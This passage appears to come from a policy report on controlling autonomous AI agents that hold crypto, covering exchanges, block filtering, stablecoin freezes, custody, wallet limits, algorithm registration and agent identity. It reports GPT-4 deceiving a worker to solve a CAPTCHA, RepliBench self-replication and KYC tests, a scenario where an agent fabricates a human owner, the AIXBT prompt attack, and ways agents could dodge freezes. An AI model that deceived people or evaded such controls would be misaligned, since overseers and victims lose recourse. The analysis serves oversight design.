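Losing access to centralised exchanges would hurt some bots far more than others. Sandwich bots do not need these exchanges, but the largest searchers in Wu and colleagues' study use them for one side of every arbitrage. If Binance and its main rivals closed such a searcher's accounts, it could no longer complete its most profitable trades.

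More operators need an exchange to turn crypto into ordinary money, which they use to pay rent, wages and taxes. Marino and Juels identify these entry and exit points as places where crypto can still sometimes be controlled. The analytics firm Chainalysis estimated that in 2023 about 72% of the illicit crypto sent to services that convert it into ordinary money went to five of them. Action by those five services could therefore affect most of the known flow.

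That estimate covers only addresses that investigators have already linked to crime, and the money may move elsewhere when a large exchange tightens its rules. An exchange also sees a customer's deposits, but not the program that earned them. If an agent's operator cashes out through an ordinary personal account, the exchange may have no reason to suspect that an agent is involved. To avoid a strict exchange, an agent has to find a lax one and accept worse prices and a greater risk of losing the money there.

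### A natural experiment in filtering

Blockchains offer another place to intervene, because somebody has to put each transaction into a block. After Tornado Cash was sanctioned, many relays and some builders began to filter out transactions involving the sanctioned addresses.

Around 80% of Ethereum blocks complied with the sanctions in November 2022, according to The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%*. The share later fell to 27% as validators switched to relays that did not filter. Switching costs a validator nothing, according to MEV Watch, a site that campaigns against filtering. But in December 2023, CoinDesk's *Ethereum's 'Censorship' Problem Is Getting Worse* reported that four of the five biggest block builders were excluding sanctioned transactions.

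Even at its height, the filtering delayed transactions rather than stopping them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: MEV Countermeasures*, found that sanctioned transactions waited a median of 14.93 seconds to enter a block, compared with 8.87 seconds for others. A simple calculation shows why the delay was so short. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds. If a share f of blocks is filtered, and each block is filtered or not independently of the last, the average extra wait in seconds is:

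Extra wait = 12 × f ÷ (1 − f)

| Share of blocks filtered | Average extra wait |
|---|---|
| 27% | 4 seconds |
| 80% | 48 seconds |
| 99% | 20 minutes |
| 100% | Forever |

Filters do little to stop a transaction until they cover the last few per cent of blocks. The six-second difference that Yang and colleagues measured is smaller than the 48 seconds in the table, partly because a median is less affected by long waits and partly because the filters missed some transactions. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that every relay that promised to comply had let some sanctioned transactions through. The largest gaps followed updates to the sanctions list. Yang and colleagues report that none of the complying relays adapted promptly when the US government added addresses on 8 November 2022.

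Use of the mixer also recovered by one measure. In *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024) treated the sanctions as a test of whether governments can regulate a system that nobody runs. The sanctions had an immediate and lasting effect on the number of transactions and the variety of users. But net flows into most of the mixer's pools returned to their earlier level and then exceeded it, according to a summary of the study published by Switzerland's central bank. Filtering alone does not explain the drop in use, since the sanctions also exposed American users to prosecution.

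Ledger Insights instead concludes from the same study that Ethereum's resistance to censorship is fragile, because most participants complied. Both readings are reasonable. Filtering failed because a minority of blocks remained unfiltered, but a few companies could have filtered many of those too. Wu and colleagues found that three builders dominated the block-building market in 2025.

A blockchain with fewer gatekeepers might filter more effectively. On BNB Smart Chain, which Binance launched, only approved builders can bid to fill a block. *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026) found that these builders already drop valid transactions that would reduce their profit. Ordinary transactions often arrive too late for the chain's three-second bidding, and transactions that use privacy tools fare worst. The study did not find builders there enforcing sanctions, but it found nothing to prevent them from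 adopting the filters that some companies use on Ethereum.

How much a delay matters depends on what the agent is doing. An arbitrage bot that has to wait one extra block will usually lose the trade to a rival, but an extra minute hardly affects an agent paying for next month's server.

Recognizing AI agents is a bigger obstacle. Builders could filter Tornado Cash because its contracts have fixed addresses that anyone can put on a list, but an AI agent can easily create a new address. Investigators could sometimes trace money from the old address to the new one, but the relays' slow response in November 2022 suggests that a list of agents' addresses would usually be out of date.

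### When agents pay in stablecoins

Exchanges have the most power over people who need ordinary money. An agent needs computing power, which some hosting companies sell for stablecoins. Marino and Juels expect stablecoins to reduce the need for centralised exchanges for this reason. An agent that earned 300 USDC by selling data could pay 200 USDC to rent a server and keep the rest, without opening an exchange account. If it earned ether, it could swap the ether for USDC in a decentralised pool.

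The hosting company, however, still has to pay for electricity, staff and taxes, mostly in ordinary money. It will therefore convert at least some of its stablecoins, and the exchange that converts them can set conditions, such as requiring the host to check its customers or to close the accounts of agents that investigators have identified. This would resemble the pressure on Solana's validators.

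The exchange would know much less about the agent than if the agent were a direct customer. It would see only a hosting company depositing the combined payments of perhaps thousands of customers, most of them harmless. Blocking the deposits would harm all of them, so the host would have to identify the agent. The host could also use an exchange with less strict requirements, or pay some of its suppliers in stablecoins so that it had less money to convert.

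Agents still buy very little in this way. If such payments become common, exchanges will remain a useful check on operators who want to spend an agent's profits, but a weak check on an agent that spends its income on keeping itself running. The companies best placed to stop such an agent will be its server host and the issuer of the stablecoin it pays with.

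## Custody as a point of control

An agent that pays for its server in stablecoins may never need an exchange, but other companies and other software can still block its payments:

- The issuer of a stablecoin can freeze the token at any address.
- A custodian, meaning a company that keeps keys for other people, can refuse to sign a payment.
- The wallet's own rules can reject a payment that breaks a limit the agent has no power to change.

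A token's issuer can freeze it in anyone's wallet but usually acts after something has gone wrong. Custodians and wallet rules can stop a payment before it happens, but only if somebody chose a wallet with those controls for the agent.

### How an issuer freezes a token

A wallet that shows 500 USDC does not contain any tokens. Circle's smart contract keeps a list of addresses and balances, and the wallet's key only lets its holder ask the contract for a change. A freeze works as follows:

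1. A court, the police or the issuer's own staff pick out an address.
2. The issuer signs a transaction that tells the contract to add the address to its deny list.
3. The transaction waits for a place in a block, like any other.
4. From then on, the contract checks the list before every transfer and cancels any that comes from a listed address.

The agent's key still produces valid signatures, but they no longer move that token. Any ether at the same address stays free.

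A frozen address can still receive USDT under Tether's contract, as *CeFi vs. DeFi* (2021) explains, while Circle's contract blocks transfers in both directions, according to CryptoRank. Bitquery's *The Tether Freeze Regime* reports that people have paid $918 million into USDT addresses that Tether had already frozen.

Tether can also delete a frozen balance and issue the same amount elsewhere. On 18 June 2025 it deleted almost $196 million in 24 seconds. Whether Circle can do anything similar is in dispute. ICIJ's *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say* describes a Wisconsin case in which Circle immediately obeyed a court order to freeze about 381,000 stolen USDC. A later warrant required it to invalidate those tokens and issue new ones. Circle said it could not, and state prosecutors accused it of disobeying the court.

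### What the GENIUS Act requires

The GENIUS Act, which became US law on 18 July 2025, requires US stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze their tokens when they receive a lawful court order, as AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* explains. The Act takes effect on 18 January 2027. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has finished its rules on reserves, redemption and some custody services. Its rules on money laundering and sanctions are still to come.

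A court order takes time to obtain, so how quickly funds can be frozen depends partly on whether issuers will act without one. Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, has said that the company freezes USDC only when a court orders it to, according to Blockport's *Circle will not freeze USDC without court order*. Circle's written policy is a little wider, because it also mentions security incidents. Critics cited by CryptoRank say the company acted too slowly in 15 thefts since 2022, totaling $420 million.

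Tether has blacklisted far more addresses on Ethereum than Circle has, 3,068 to 808 by Bitquery's count. Few of either company's freezes follow a public sanctions decision. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,113 frozen addresses on Ethereum and found only 41 on the US sanctions list. Court records accounted for another 139.

### The totals so far

Until October 2026, nearly all the frozen money was in USDT. AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025* put the three-year totals at $3.29 billion for Tether and $109 million for Circle. Bitquery found that Tether froze 11,045 addresses between 2017 and 12 August 2026, which held $5.85 billion when frozen. Tether later released about $750 million of this and has destroyed $1.43 billion of USDT at frozen addresses. Tether's own running total was $4.4 billion in April, according to FXStreet's *Tether aids US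 law enforcement in freezing $344M in USDT* (2026).

North Korean hackers stole more than $6 billion from Binance. *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Circle froze $823 million and Tether more than 1.5 billion USDT. In November, the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion* (2026) that the government was seeking forfeiture of over $1.1 billion of the stolen money. *Circle Could Mint $1.17B in USDC After Binance Hack* (2026) says the government is seeking $1.17 billion in frozen USDC on 18 blockchains. Circle cannot move the original tokens but could issue new ones to replace them, much as the Wisconsin warrant had required.

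Adding the Binance freezes to the earlier counts brings the known totals to at least $7.3 billion frozen by Tether and about $1.3 billion by Circle. One theft accounts for roughly nine tenths of Circle's total.

### When the money leaves first

An issuer can lose time both in finding an address and in freezing it, and finding it usually takes longer. Addresses that Tether froze within a week of their first deposit had already sent out 41% of the money they received on Ethereum and 72% on Tron. For addresses frozen after more than six months, the shares were 88% and 99%. Bitquery attributes these outflows to delay, but an address that has been open longer has also had more time to make ordinary payments. A few very large accounts also make up much of the totals, and the typical frozen address on Ethereum had sent out nothing before the freeze.

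The second delay arises partly from a safety measure. Wu, Bai and colleagues traced the commands that control Tether's deny list on Ethereum to a wallet with several owners, although Bitquery writes that a single key controls the list. One owner submits the freeze on the public ledger. It takes effect only after others have confirmed it, and the target can see it in the meantime. AMLBot's *Tether Freeze Gap Becomes Laundering Loophole for Criminals* describes one gap of 44 minutes and estimates that more than $78 million was moved out during such gaps on Ethereum and Tron. Tether could eliminate most of this gap by collecting the signatures privately and publishing them together.

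Even a freeze that needs no further signatures takes effect only once it is included in a block, and a transfer out of the address may get there first. Wu, Bai and colleagues found that at least 7.3% of the USDT addresses and 18.7% of the USDC addresses were already empty when the freeze took effect. The money left in the last four minutes or so before the freeze in only nine cases, with a median of $3.8 million. Far more, about $1.6 billion, left between one day and three months before the freeze. Some of this was probably ordinary business, because the researchers count any outflow of at least $1,000 that is also at least a tenth of the available balance.

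Issuers can freeze stablecoins quickly when a victim reports a theft immediately. After the Binance theft, they froze about $2.4 billion within roughly the first hour, according to EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026). They could not freeze the rest. The thief who trapped jaredfromsubway.eth soon exchanged the stolen stablecoins and wrapped ether for about 4,427 ether, which nobody can freeze, as The Block reports. An agent that expected a freeze could make the same exchange in seconds, for a fee of well under 1% at a large pool.

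### A custodian's refusal

A custodian can stop a payment in ether as easily as one in USDC, because neither can go through until the custodian signs it. The agent sends a request with the recipient and the amount. The custodian's computers check that the request comes from the right customer and is within the customer's limits, and they screen the recipient. They sign the transaction and send it to the blockchain only if every check passes. The custodian can also suspend the whole account, and a court can order it to do so.

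Some custodians use multi-party schemes, in which the agent's program and the company each hold one share of the key and compute signatures together without ever assembling it. Algithami presents such schemes as protection against the theft of a single key. They also change who controls the money, because the company can still refuse to sign but cannot spend the funds without the agent's share unless someone has kept a spare.

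A custodian holds many people's money in one place, which gives thieves more reason to attack it. Binance was the custodian of the $6 billion that the hackers took. A developer who moves an agent's money from a private key to a custodian removes the risk that the agent will spend without limit, but takes on the risk that the custodian will be robbed.

### Limits inside the wallet

A developer can get similar protection without a custodian by keeping the money in a smart contract. An ordinary address obeys any valid signature from its key. A contract wallet can apply further tests first, and the computers that maintain the blockchain enforce them. The owner keeps a master key away from the agent, gives the agent a weaker key, and chooses among several kinds of limit:

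- A spending cap sets the most the agent can pay in one transaction or one day.
- A list of approved recipients blocks payments to any other address.
- A time delay holds large payments for, say, 24 hours, during which the owner can cancel them.
- A multiple-signature rule requires a second key, usually a person's, for some or all payments.
- A session key works only for a few hours or for one task, and then expires.

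Suppose an agent has a session key that lasts eight hours, with a cap of $200 and permission to pay two data suppliers. If it tries to pay a third company, the contract rejects the transaction, even if the agent has a good reason and its signature is valid. Only someone with the master key can change the list. Coinbase's wallets for agents have similar controls, including limits on how often an agent can pay, but these run on Coinbase's own computers.

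A cap also lets the owner calculate the largest possible loss. If an agent is limited to $500 a day and its owner checks it every three days, an attacker who takes it over can steal at most $1,500 before the owner finds out.

### AIXBT and Lobstar Wilde

At 2 a.m. UTC on 18 March 2025, an attacker got into the dashboard used to run AIXBT, a bot that comments on crypto markets, and queued two prompts telling it to send money, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*. The bot sent 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,200. In The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), the bot's maintainer denies that anyone manipulated the agent itself. If that is correct, a model better at spotting tricks might not have helped, because the prompts came through the operator's own dashboard.

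In February 2026, the agent Lobstar Wilde tried to give a stranger about $300 worth of LOBSTAR, a memecoin that other people had named after it, but sent all 52 million tokens it had, worth roughly $450,000. The best source for this is *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which the agent's operator, Nik Pash, wrote under the name pashpashpash. Other accounts differ. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) repeats the bot's own figure of about a quarter of a million dollars, while Marino and Juels describe a $100 tip in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, that turned into $450,000.

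That sum is the market price multiplied by the number of tokens. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* values the gift at $441,000 and reports that the recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000.

The error began when a tool name longer than 200 characters crashed the agent's session and Pash started a new one. The agent relearned from its old messages to tip people who begged for money, but not that the coin's creator had given it 5% of the supply, because it had never written that down. It bought $300 worth of the coin, checked its balance, saw 52 million tokens and assumed that it had just bought them all.

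| Limit | AIXBT | Lobstar Wilde |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of $1,000 a day | Cuts the loss to $1,000 a day | Blocks the gift, if the cap covers LOBSTAR |
| Approved recipients | Blocks both payments | Blocks the gift, and every other tip to a stranger |
| 24-hour delay on large payments | Gives the team time to cancel | Gives Pash time to cancel |
| Second signature | Works if the signer checks the recipient | Works if the signer sees the true amount |
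| Session key alone | No help during a live session | No help, because the new session gets a new key |

For AIXBT, the list of recipients is the best choice, provided that nobody can edit it from the dashboard. Otherwise, an attacker with access to the dashboard could have added an address. A cap fits Lobstar Wilde better, because it existed partly to give money to strangers. But a cap in dollars requires a price for each token, and a developer who thought only of the SOL in the wallet might have left out the price of LOBSTAR.

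Pash had in effect set one limit by giving Lobstar Wilde only $50,000. Brokers now recommend a similar limit. Robinhood, for example, gives a customer's AI agent a separately funded account. This works as long as only the owner can add money. Lobstar Wilde lost nine times what Pash had put in, because strangers had sent it the rest.

### How limits fail

Pash told the agent to make no mistakes, but such an instruction depends on the same software whose errors it is meant to prevent. A spending counter in the agent's own code is only slightly better. Rodrigo Coelho, head of the software company Edge & Node, calls it "a bad bet" that the bug that makes an agent run out of control will leave its budget counter intact. Mavrou's *AI Agents Can Trade Markets While You Sleep* quotes him on two agents that asked each other for clarification for 11 days and ran up $47,000 in charges for software services.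 A limit in a separate wallet contract would still work despite such a bug. But it would not have prevented this loss if the suppliers billed an account rather than the wallet, so the limit has to apply wherever the agent can incur a debt.

Human approval can also fail when the approvers see false information. *North Korean Hackers Steal $1.5B in Cryptocurrency* (Schneier, 2025) describes how hackers robbed the exchange Bybit, where several people had to sign the transfer. The hackers altered what appeared on the signers' screens so that the transaction looked normal, and every signature was genuine.

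An agent can mislead a signer by mistake. If Lobstar Wilde had asked Pash to approve its payment, it would have described a $300 tip, because that is what it was trying to send. The wallet therefore needs to show the signer the amount and recipient from the transaction itself, not the agent's summary.

Reviewing many payments also tires people. At 20 seconds per payment, an agent that makes 500 payments a day would take up almost three hours of a reviewer's time, nearly all of it spent on harmless requests. The reviewer will probably soon start approving requests without reading them. Spending caps can deal with the small payments, leaving a person to review only the few unusual ones. TRM Labs favours this combination of caps and human review in *Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime*.

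Limits also cost money. A 24-hour delay, for example, would put an arbitrage bot out of business. Pash wanted his agent to have desires and autonomy rather than a list of prohibitions. This choice did not obviously hurt him, because the mistake made the agent famous, and trading fees from its coin lifted the wallet above $300,000 by the end of the day.

Companies that offer trading agents have limited reason to require limits on the agents' transfers. Finder read the terms of five such companies, including Robinhood and Coinbase, and found that all five leave the risk of a bad investment decision with the customer. Liability to third parties could give companies more reason to require limits. TRM Labs expects investigators to ask whether an operator set value caps and restricted who could receive funds, and to treat the absence of these controls as a possible sign of negligence.

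### Innocent holders

A stablecoin issuer that can freeze an agent's money can also freeze anyone else's holdings of that coin. In January 2026 Tether blocked $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company, according to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026), which notes that issuers can act fast but at their own discretion. The coin's contract blocks any address on the issuer's deny list, whether it belongs to a thief or a political opponent, so a government that controls an issuer could use the list against either.

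Mistaken freezes are easier to document than abusive ones. Early in 2026, Circle froze 16 business wallets because of a sealed lawsuit in New York. One was a bridge, a contract that moves many users' tokens between blockchains, so the freeze affected people with no part in the case. The investigator ZachXBT called it perhaps "the single most incompetent freeze I have seen". The Block's *Circle unfreezes one of 16 blacklisted USDC wallets following backlash* reports that the first business to regain access had 130,966 USDC in its wallet.

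Tether has unfrozen 1,303 addresses, after a median of 386 days on Ethereum and 49 days on Tron. It publishes no procedure for appealing a freeze. Bitquery regards the holders of these addresses as victims of error, because labelling services had flagged only four of the addresses as criminal. This evidence is weaker than it seems, since the same services have flagged only about 5% of the addresses that are still frozen. But losing access to one's money for a year is a heavy penalty, even for someone who turns out to deserve suspicion.

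Agents may have their funds frozen over someone else's theft more often than people do. Daodu (2026) warns in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* that tainted funds can put an ordinary holder's stablecoins at risk, and that not every wallet frozen after the theft belonged to the hackers. An agent that sells data to anyone who pays will sooner or later accept stolen money. Faster freezing would catch more thieves but also more of the people and agents they paid, so issuers would need to correct mistakes just as quickly.

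### Which agents custody reaches

The four tests for a point of control give different results for issuers, custodians and wallet rules.

| Test | Issuer | Custodian | Wallet rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much passes through it? | All payments in its token, none in ether | Payments from wallets whose keys it keeps | Payments from wallets built with limits |
| Can it recognise a harmful agent? | Rarely without a report, as it sees only addresses | Often, as it has a customer and a record of requests | No, it checks only amounts, addresses and times |
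| Can it act in time? | Sometimes within an hour, often after months | Yes, before it signs | Yes, before the money moves |
| What does it cost to go round it? | A small fee to swap into ether | Little, unless limits stop the agent moving its money out | Little, unless limits stop the agent moving its money out |

An agent can easily create a new key, but a custodian's limits can slow or block the transfer of money to it. With a cap of $100 a day, an agent would need 100 days to move $10,000 to a wallet of its own. If the custodian allowed payments only to approved recipients, and the agent's wallet was not among them, the agent could not move any of it. These limits apply only to money the custodian already holds. An agent that earns an income could give its customers the address of its own wallet, and their payments would never reach the custodian.

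Custody therefore works best for the agents that companies are now deploying, whose developers supply the wallet and most of the money. It would probably have prevented both accidents, and it can contain an agent that errs, is tricked or overspends. It gives much less control over an agent that creates its own wallet, and none over one whose only key is in a trusted execution environment. The issuer can still freeze such an agent's stablecoins if somebody identifies the address before the agent exchanges them. Once the agent holds only ether, only the people it wants to pay can still refuse its money.

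## Identity as a point of control

A hosting company that wants to refuse an agent's ether first has to know that the agent is paying. The payment does not reveal this, because a signature shows only that someone had the key. An identity check could reveal it, but "identity" covers three questions, and a system that answers one may be useless for the others.

| Question | Who might ask it | What can answer it |
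|---|---|---|
| Is this a program? | A website that wants one account per person | A puzzle that software finds hard, or proof of personhood |
| Which program is it? | A regulator looking for every trade by the same faulty algorithm | A number on each order, or a fingerprint of the code |
| Who answers for it? | A victim who wants to sue | A KYC check, or a register of responsible people |

Everyone knew that Knight Capital was responsible for its runaway trades, but its own staff could not tell which code was making them. Anyone could look up the contract that made the trades for the bot jaredfromsubway.eth, but nobody knew who operated it. Truth Terminal's operator, Andy Ayrey, was well known, but readers had to take his word that a program was writing the posts.

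### Registering algorithms

Stock markets have years of experience with numbering trading programs. Germany passed a law on high-frequency trading in 2013. Its drafters mainly wanted to find out whether particular strategies were causing manipulative price movements, according to a study by Nathan Coombs described in The Regulatory Review's *Evaluating Germany’s Success in Regulating High-Frequency Trading* (2016). Since 1 April 2014, firms that trade directly on the Frankfurt Stock Exchange have had to flag the algorithms they use. Supervisors can ask about a flagged algorithm's strategy, settings and limits at any time, according to Eurex's *High-frequency trading*.

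The scheme started badly. Karsten Hiestermann, an exchange supervisor in the state of Hesse, admitted that officials had underestimated the difficulties and that "the quality of surveillance suffered", according to Markets Media's *German Regulator Warns on Algo Tagging*.

The European Union has applied a similar system since January 2018. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2016), an exchange must record the member firm that sent each order, that firm's client, the person or algorithm that made the investment decision, and the person or algorithm responsible for carrying it out. The exchange must keep the records for five years and give them to regulators on request.

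Suppose a bank's algorithm 17 decides to buy shares for a pension fund, and its algorithm 22 splits the order into smaller ones. The exchange records the bank, the fund and both algorithm numbers. If the trades look like manipulation, a regulator can ask for every other order from algorithm 17. But the exchange only has to record the client for whom its member sent the order. If that client is another broker, the record does not name the broker's customer.

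Each firm assigns its own numbers, so the records also depend on what the firm counts as one algorithm. ESMA (2026) warns that firms may under-report algorithms, count trading across many instruments and markets as a single strategy, or claim to have thousands of strategies. Supervisors still find it hard to tell which strategy caused a problem when several algorithms run at once, even though the numbering system was mainly meant to help them do this.

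ESMA treats trading as algorithmic if a program sets the price, timing or quantity of an order, even when a person approves the order before it goes out. This would cover an AI agent that drafts trades for a human to confirm, but not one that only points out an opportunity to a person who then places the trade without an algorithm.

### India and China

In India, *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from the securities regulator SEBI, covers ordinary investors who trade by program through a broker. The broker needs the exchange's permission for each algorithm and its approval for any change. Every order from an algorithm must carry an identifier issued by the exchange, which can use a kill switch on all orders with the same identifier. The broker may accept orders only from internet addresses it has approved. It is also responsible for complaints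 about algorithm suppliers, which SEBI does not regulate directly.

The framework was due to start on 1 August 2025, but SEBI (2025) postponed it to 1 October. Most brokers needed more time to change their systems, so SEBI then let those that were not ready start later. The framework has applied to every broker since 1 April 2026, so there has been little time to gather evidence of its effects.

Investors who write their own programs have to register them only above a certain number of orders per second. This exemption gives brokers a reason to put customers in that category. In November 2026 the National Stock Exchange (NSE) warned brokers against classing ordinary investors as "tech-savvy", according to Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026). Brokers must have each such client sign a statement that they qualify. The penalty for not having one is 5,000 rupees per client, capped at 100,000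 rupees (a little over $1,000), so a broker pays nothing more for violations beyond the 20th client.

The exchange's computers automatically reject an order if a digit in its identifier field has a disallowed value, according to an NSE notice. This catches malformed identifiers but not a valid identifier that belongs to a different program.

An AI agent would be awkward to register in India. The securities regulator, SEBI, treats an algorithm as a black box if users cannot see its logic. The supplier then has to register as a research analyst, keep a detailed report on the algorithm, and register it again whenever its logic changes. It is unclear what counts as a change in logic for a language model, because rewording the prompt can change how it trades, as in Nof1's contests, while the model stays the same.

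China requires traders to file a report before they begin trading. Its stock exchanges introduced this requirement in October 2023, and national rules took effect a year later. The report covers the account, the size and source of the money, any borrowing, the type of strategy, the maximum rate of orders, and the software and its developer. If an account places or cancels at least 300 orders a second, or 20,000 a day, it counts as high-frequency, and the trader must supply more information, including the location of the servers and a plan for system failures.

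In July 2024 China's securities regulator counted just over 1,600 high-frequency accounts, more than 20% fewer than at the start of the year. Behaviour that set off the exchanges' alarms had fallen by almost 60% in three months. Registration was only one cause of these declines. In February 2024 the exchanges had barred the fund manager Lingjun from trading for three days after its accounts sold 2.57 billion yuan of shares within a minute, which gave other firms an obvious reason to slow down. Some accounts may also have stayed just below the threshold. Knowing who runs each account is still useful, as the Lingjun case shows, because an exchange can then add up the orders from all of one firm's accounts.

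### What KYC covers

A know-your-customer (KYC) check establishes who is responsible for an account. A bank or exchange collects the customer's name, date of birth and address, compares them with an identity document, and often matches the document's photograph with a live picture. If the customer is a company, the bank or exchange has to identify the people who own or control the company. It also checks the names against sanctions lists and watches for payments that don't fit what the customer has told it. These checks don't show which software will use the account, so an operator who passes them can hand the account to an agent the same day.

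Money can move to an exchange that has never checked the sender's identity. In 2019 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, extended its "travel rule" to crypto. The company sending a payment must give the receiving company the names of the sender and recipient, along with further details about the sender. FATF lets countries relax the rule for payments below $1,000. The EU has applied it to payments of any size since December 2024.

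The travel rule applies only to companies. When one agent pays another from a wallet whose key it keeps itself, no company collects a name. If a customer moves more than €1,000 from an exchange to such a wallet, EU law requires the exchange to assess whether the customer controls it. The exchange can learn about later payments from the wallet only from the blockchain.

Allen and colleagues explain that the US Treasury's financial-crime office drew a similar line in its 2013 guidance, which classed businesses that exchange or administer virtual currency as money transmitters, but not people who only hold or spend it. An agent that earns ether and uses it to pay its own bills looks more like one of those users. Allen and colleagues list avoiding traditional finance's human-ownership model as one attraction of crypto for agents, but they want better evidence that crypto works better than ordinary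 payment systems.

From 10 July 2027, the EU will forbid crypto companies to keep anonymous accounts, including accounts that use privacy coins to hide transactions. The ban will make it harder to cash out through a lax exchange in Europe. It will not stop people or programs from keeping their own keys, so it will have little effect on an agent that never opens an account.

### Agents trying to sign up

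Researchers have tested whether AI agents can get past identity checks on their own. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the skills an agent would need to copy itself. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well on 15 of the 20 task groups when scored on its best of ten attempts. Models could rent servers from cloud companies, but they struggled with know-your-customer (KYC) checks. By December 2025 the institute put the success rate of leading models on its replication tests at about 60%, up from 5% in 2023. The tasks were simpler than what an agent would face outside the laboratory, but the strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than those the institute tested.

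Evidence from real websites is more recent but less systematic. The OpenLife agents, which ran until June 2026, still needed people to get them past phone checks and puzzles. Nobody had told the agents to try hard to get in, so a determined agent might have done better.

Puzzles are already a poor way to detect software. In 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich used software to solve all the image puzzles they tried in a widely used version of Google's test. An agent can also get a person to help. When researchers tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023, it claimed to have poor eyesight and persuaded a freelance worker to solve a puzzle for it.

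A KYC check is harder to pass because the answers have to match a document and, often, a face. But the exchange learns only that a real person came forward, not whether that person will control the money or is lending their name to someone else. Criminals have long paid people to open accounts for them, and an agent with money could do the same.

### Registers and credentials for agents

ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard proposed in August 2025, lets anyone give an agent a public entry on the blockchain. An identity register issues the agent a numbered token, which points to a file describing the agent and what it can do. A second register stores customers' ratings, and a third records outside checks of the agent's work. Suzuki points out that the agent's declared identity, which the file contains, is separate from the program that runs. An operator could replace the program and keep the number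 and the good ratings. The standard doesn't require a legal name, so a customer who has been cheated may learn only a blockchain address.

Suzuki's experiment goes further towards establishing which program is running, because it ties a small network's weights to its key. But the method does not carry over easily to a language model, which gets its abilities from weights set by training. The small network's weights are in effect random numbers generated from the key, and they never change. In Suzuki's tests, networks with different keys behaved differently, but one with the same key behaved identically, so the method cannot distinguish copies that share a key. A hash of the code from a trusted execution environment could identify a trained model, but many copies of an agent would have the same hash.

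Other proposals tie the agent to a person. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues suggest that agents carry identifiers that the people and services dealing with them can see. Tobin South and colleagues worked out a version based on ordinary login systems in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). The agent presents three signed statements:

- The first identifies the user.
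- The second identifies the agent.
- The third sets out what the user has allowed the agent to do.

A hosting company could check all three before renting out a server. If the agent later misbehaved, the company would know whom to call and the user could withdraw the permission. Identifiers, like number plates, are useful partly because a missing one attracts attention. It won't if most hosts accept agents without them.

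Proof of personhood tries to show that a real human is behind an account without revealing which human. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues describe one form in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). A trusted body, such as a government, gives each person at most one credential. The holder can prove to a website that they have one, but two websites cannot tell that they are dealing with the same person.

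A credential of this kind could slow an agent that copies itself. If hosts allowed one agent per credential, 200 copies would need credentials from 200 people. But a victim could not use the credential to find out whom to sue, because it is designed to hide the holder's name. People could also rent out their credentials, as they now lend their names to open bank accounts.

### A human owner on paper

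Hu and Fangting use a fictional standard, dated 2035, to explore the strictest proposal, that every agent on a blockchain must have a human owner. They wrote the standard by playing a game in which one side makes rules and the other attacks them, with language models helping to play both sides.

Under the first set of rules, the named heir can claim an agent when its owner dies. If no heir comes forward, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a common fund. The attackers then forge proof of death, which lets a thief claim a living person's agents. The rule-makers respond by requiring several independent witnesses, a waiting period in which the supposedly dead owner can object, and stronger proof that owners and heirs are human.

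In the last round, the attacker is an agent that obeys the rules. It sets up an empty DAO and creates a fake person using bought credentials and hired helpers who complete the biometric checks. It then names this person as its heir. When the real owner dies, the register shows a verified human owner with all the paperwork in order, but an official reports being unable to arrange a meeting with the owner.

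The argument has three steps. First, the rule depends on a check that the owner is human. Second, each improvement to the check lets a verified human do more, which makes a false verification more valuable. Third, once an agent can pass the check, the rule certifies as human the agents it was supposed to catch.

The second step is convincing, and it applies to passports as much as to blockchains. States keep issuing passports despite forgery because most people have genuine ones and forgers sometimes get caught. The third step assumes that a future agent could manage the whole deception and that officials would trust the register without checking further. A false owner would also have to answer letters, pay taxes and appear in court. If officials asked a random sample of owners to come in, they would find some of the false ones.

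Hu and Fangting also point out that nobody has to follow a standard on a blockchain that is open to everyone, so an agent could ignore it. The standard would be effective only if hosts, exchanges and stablecoin issuers refused to deal with agents that had no registered owner.

### Tracing an owner nobody declared

Investigators can sometimes find an owner without any register. Addresses that one person controls often share a source of money, similar code or the same habits. Heimbach and colleagues used such links to trace seven sandwich bots to one entity. To name the entity, investigators usually need a company that has verified its customers' identities.

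The investigation into the 2016 theft of 119,754 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex shows how tracing transactions can be combined with identifying account holders. Investigators followed the coins through thousands of transactions, some of which led to exchange accounts connected with Ilya Lichtenstein and Heather Morgan. They then searched Lichtenstein's online storage under a warrant and found a file with the private keys. In February 2022, police arrested the couple and the government seized bitcoin worth $3.6 billion.

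Tracing would also make Hu and Fangting's false owner harder to maintain. The blockchain might show that the supposed owner never put any money in and that the agent paid the people who enrolled. This would expose the deception without identifying anyone to hold responsible, since the trail could end at the agent. Tracing can fail even when a person operates the bot, as with the anonymous operator of jaredfromsubway.eth.

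### How a court reached Ooki DAO

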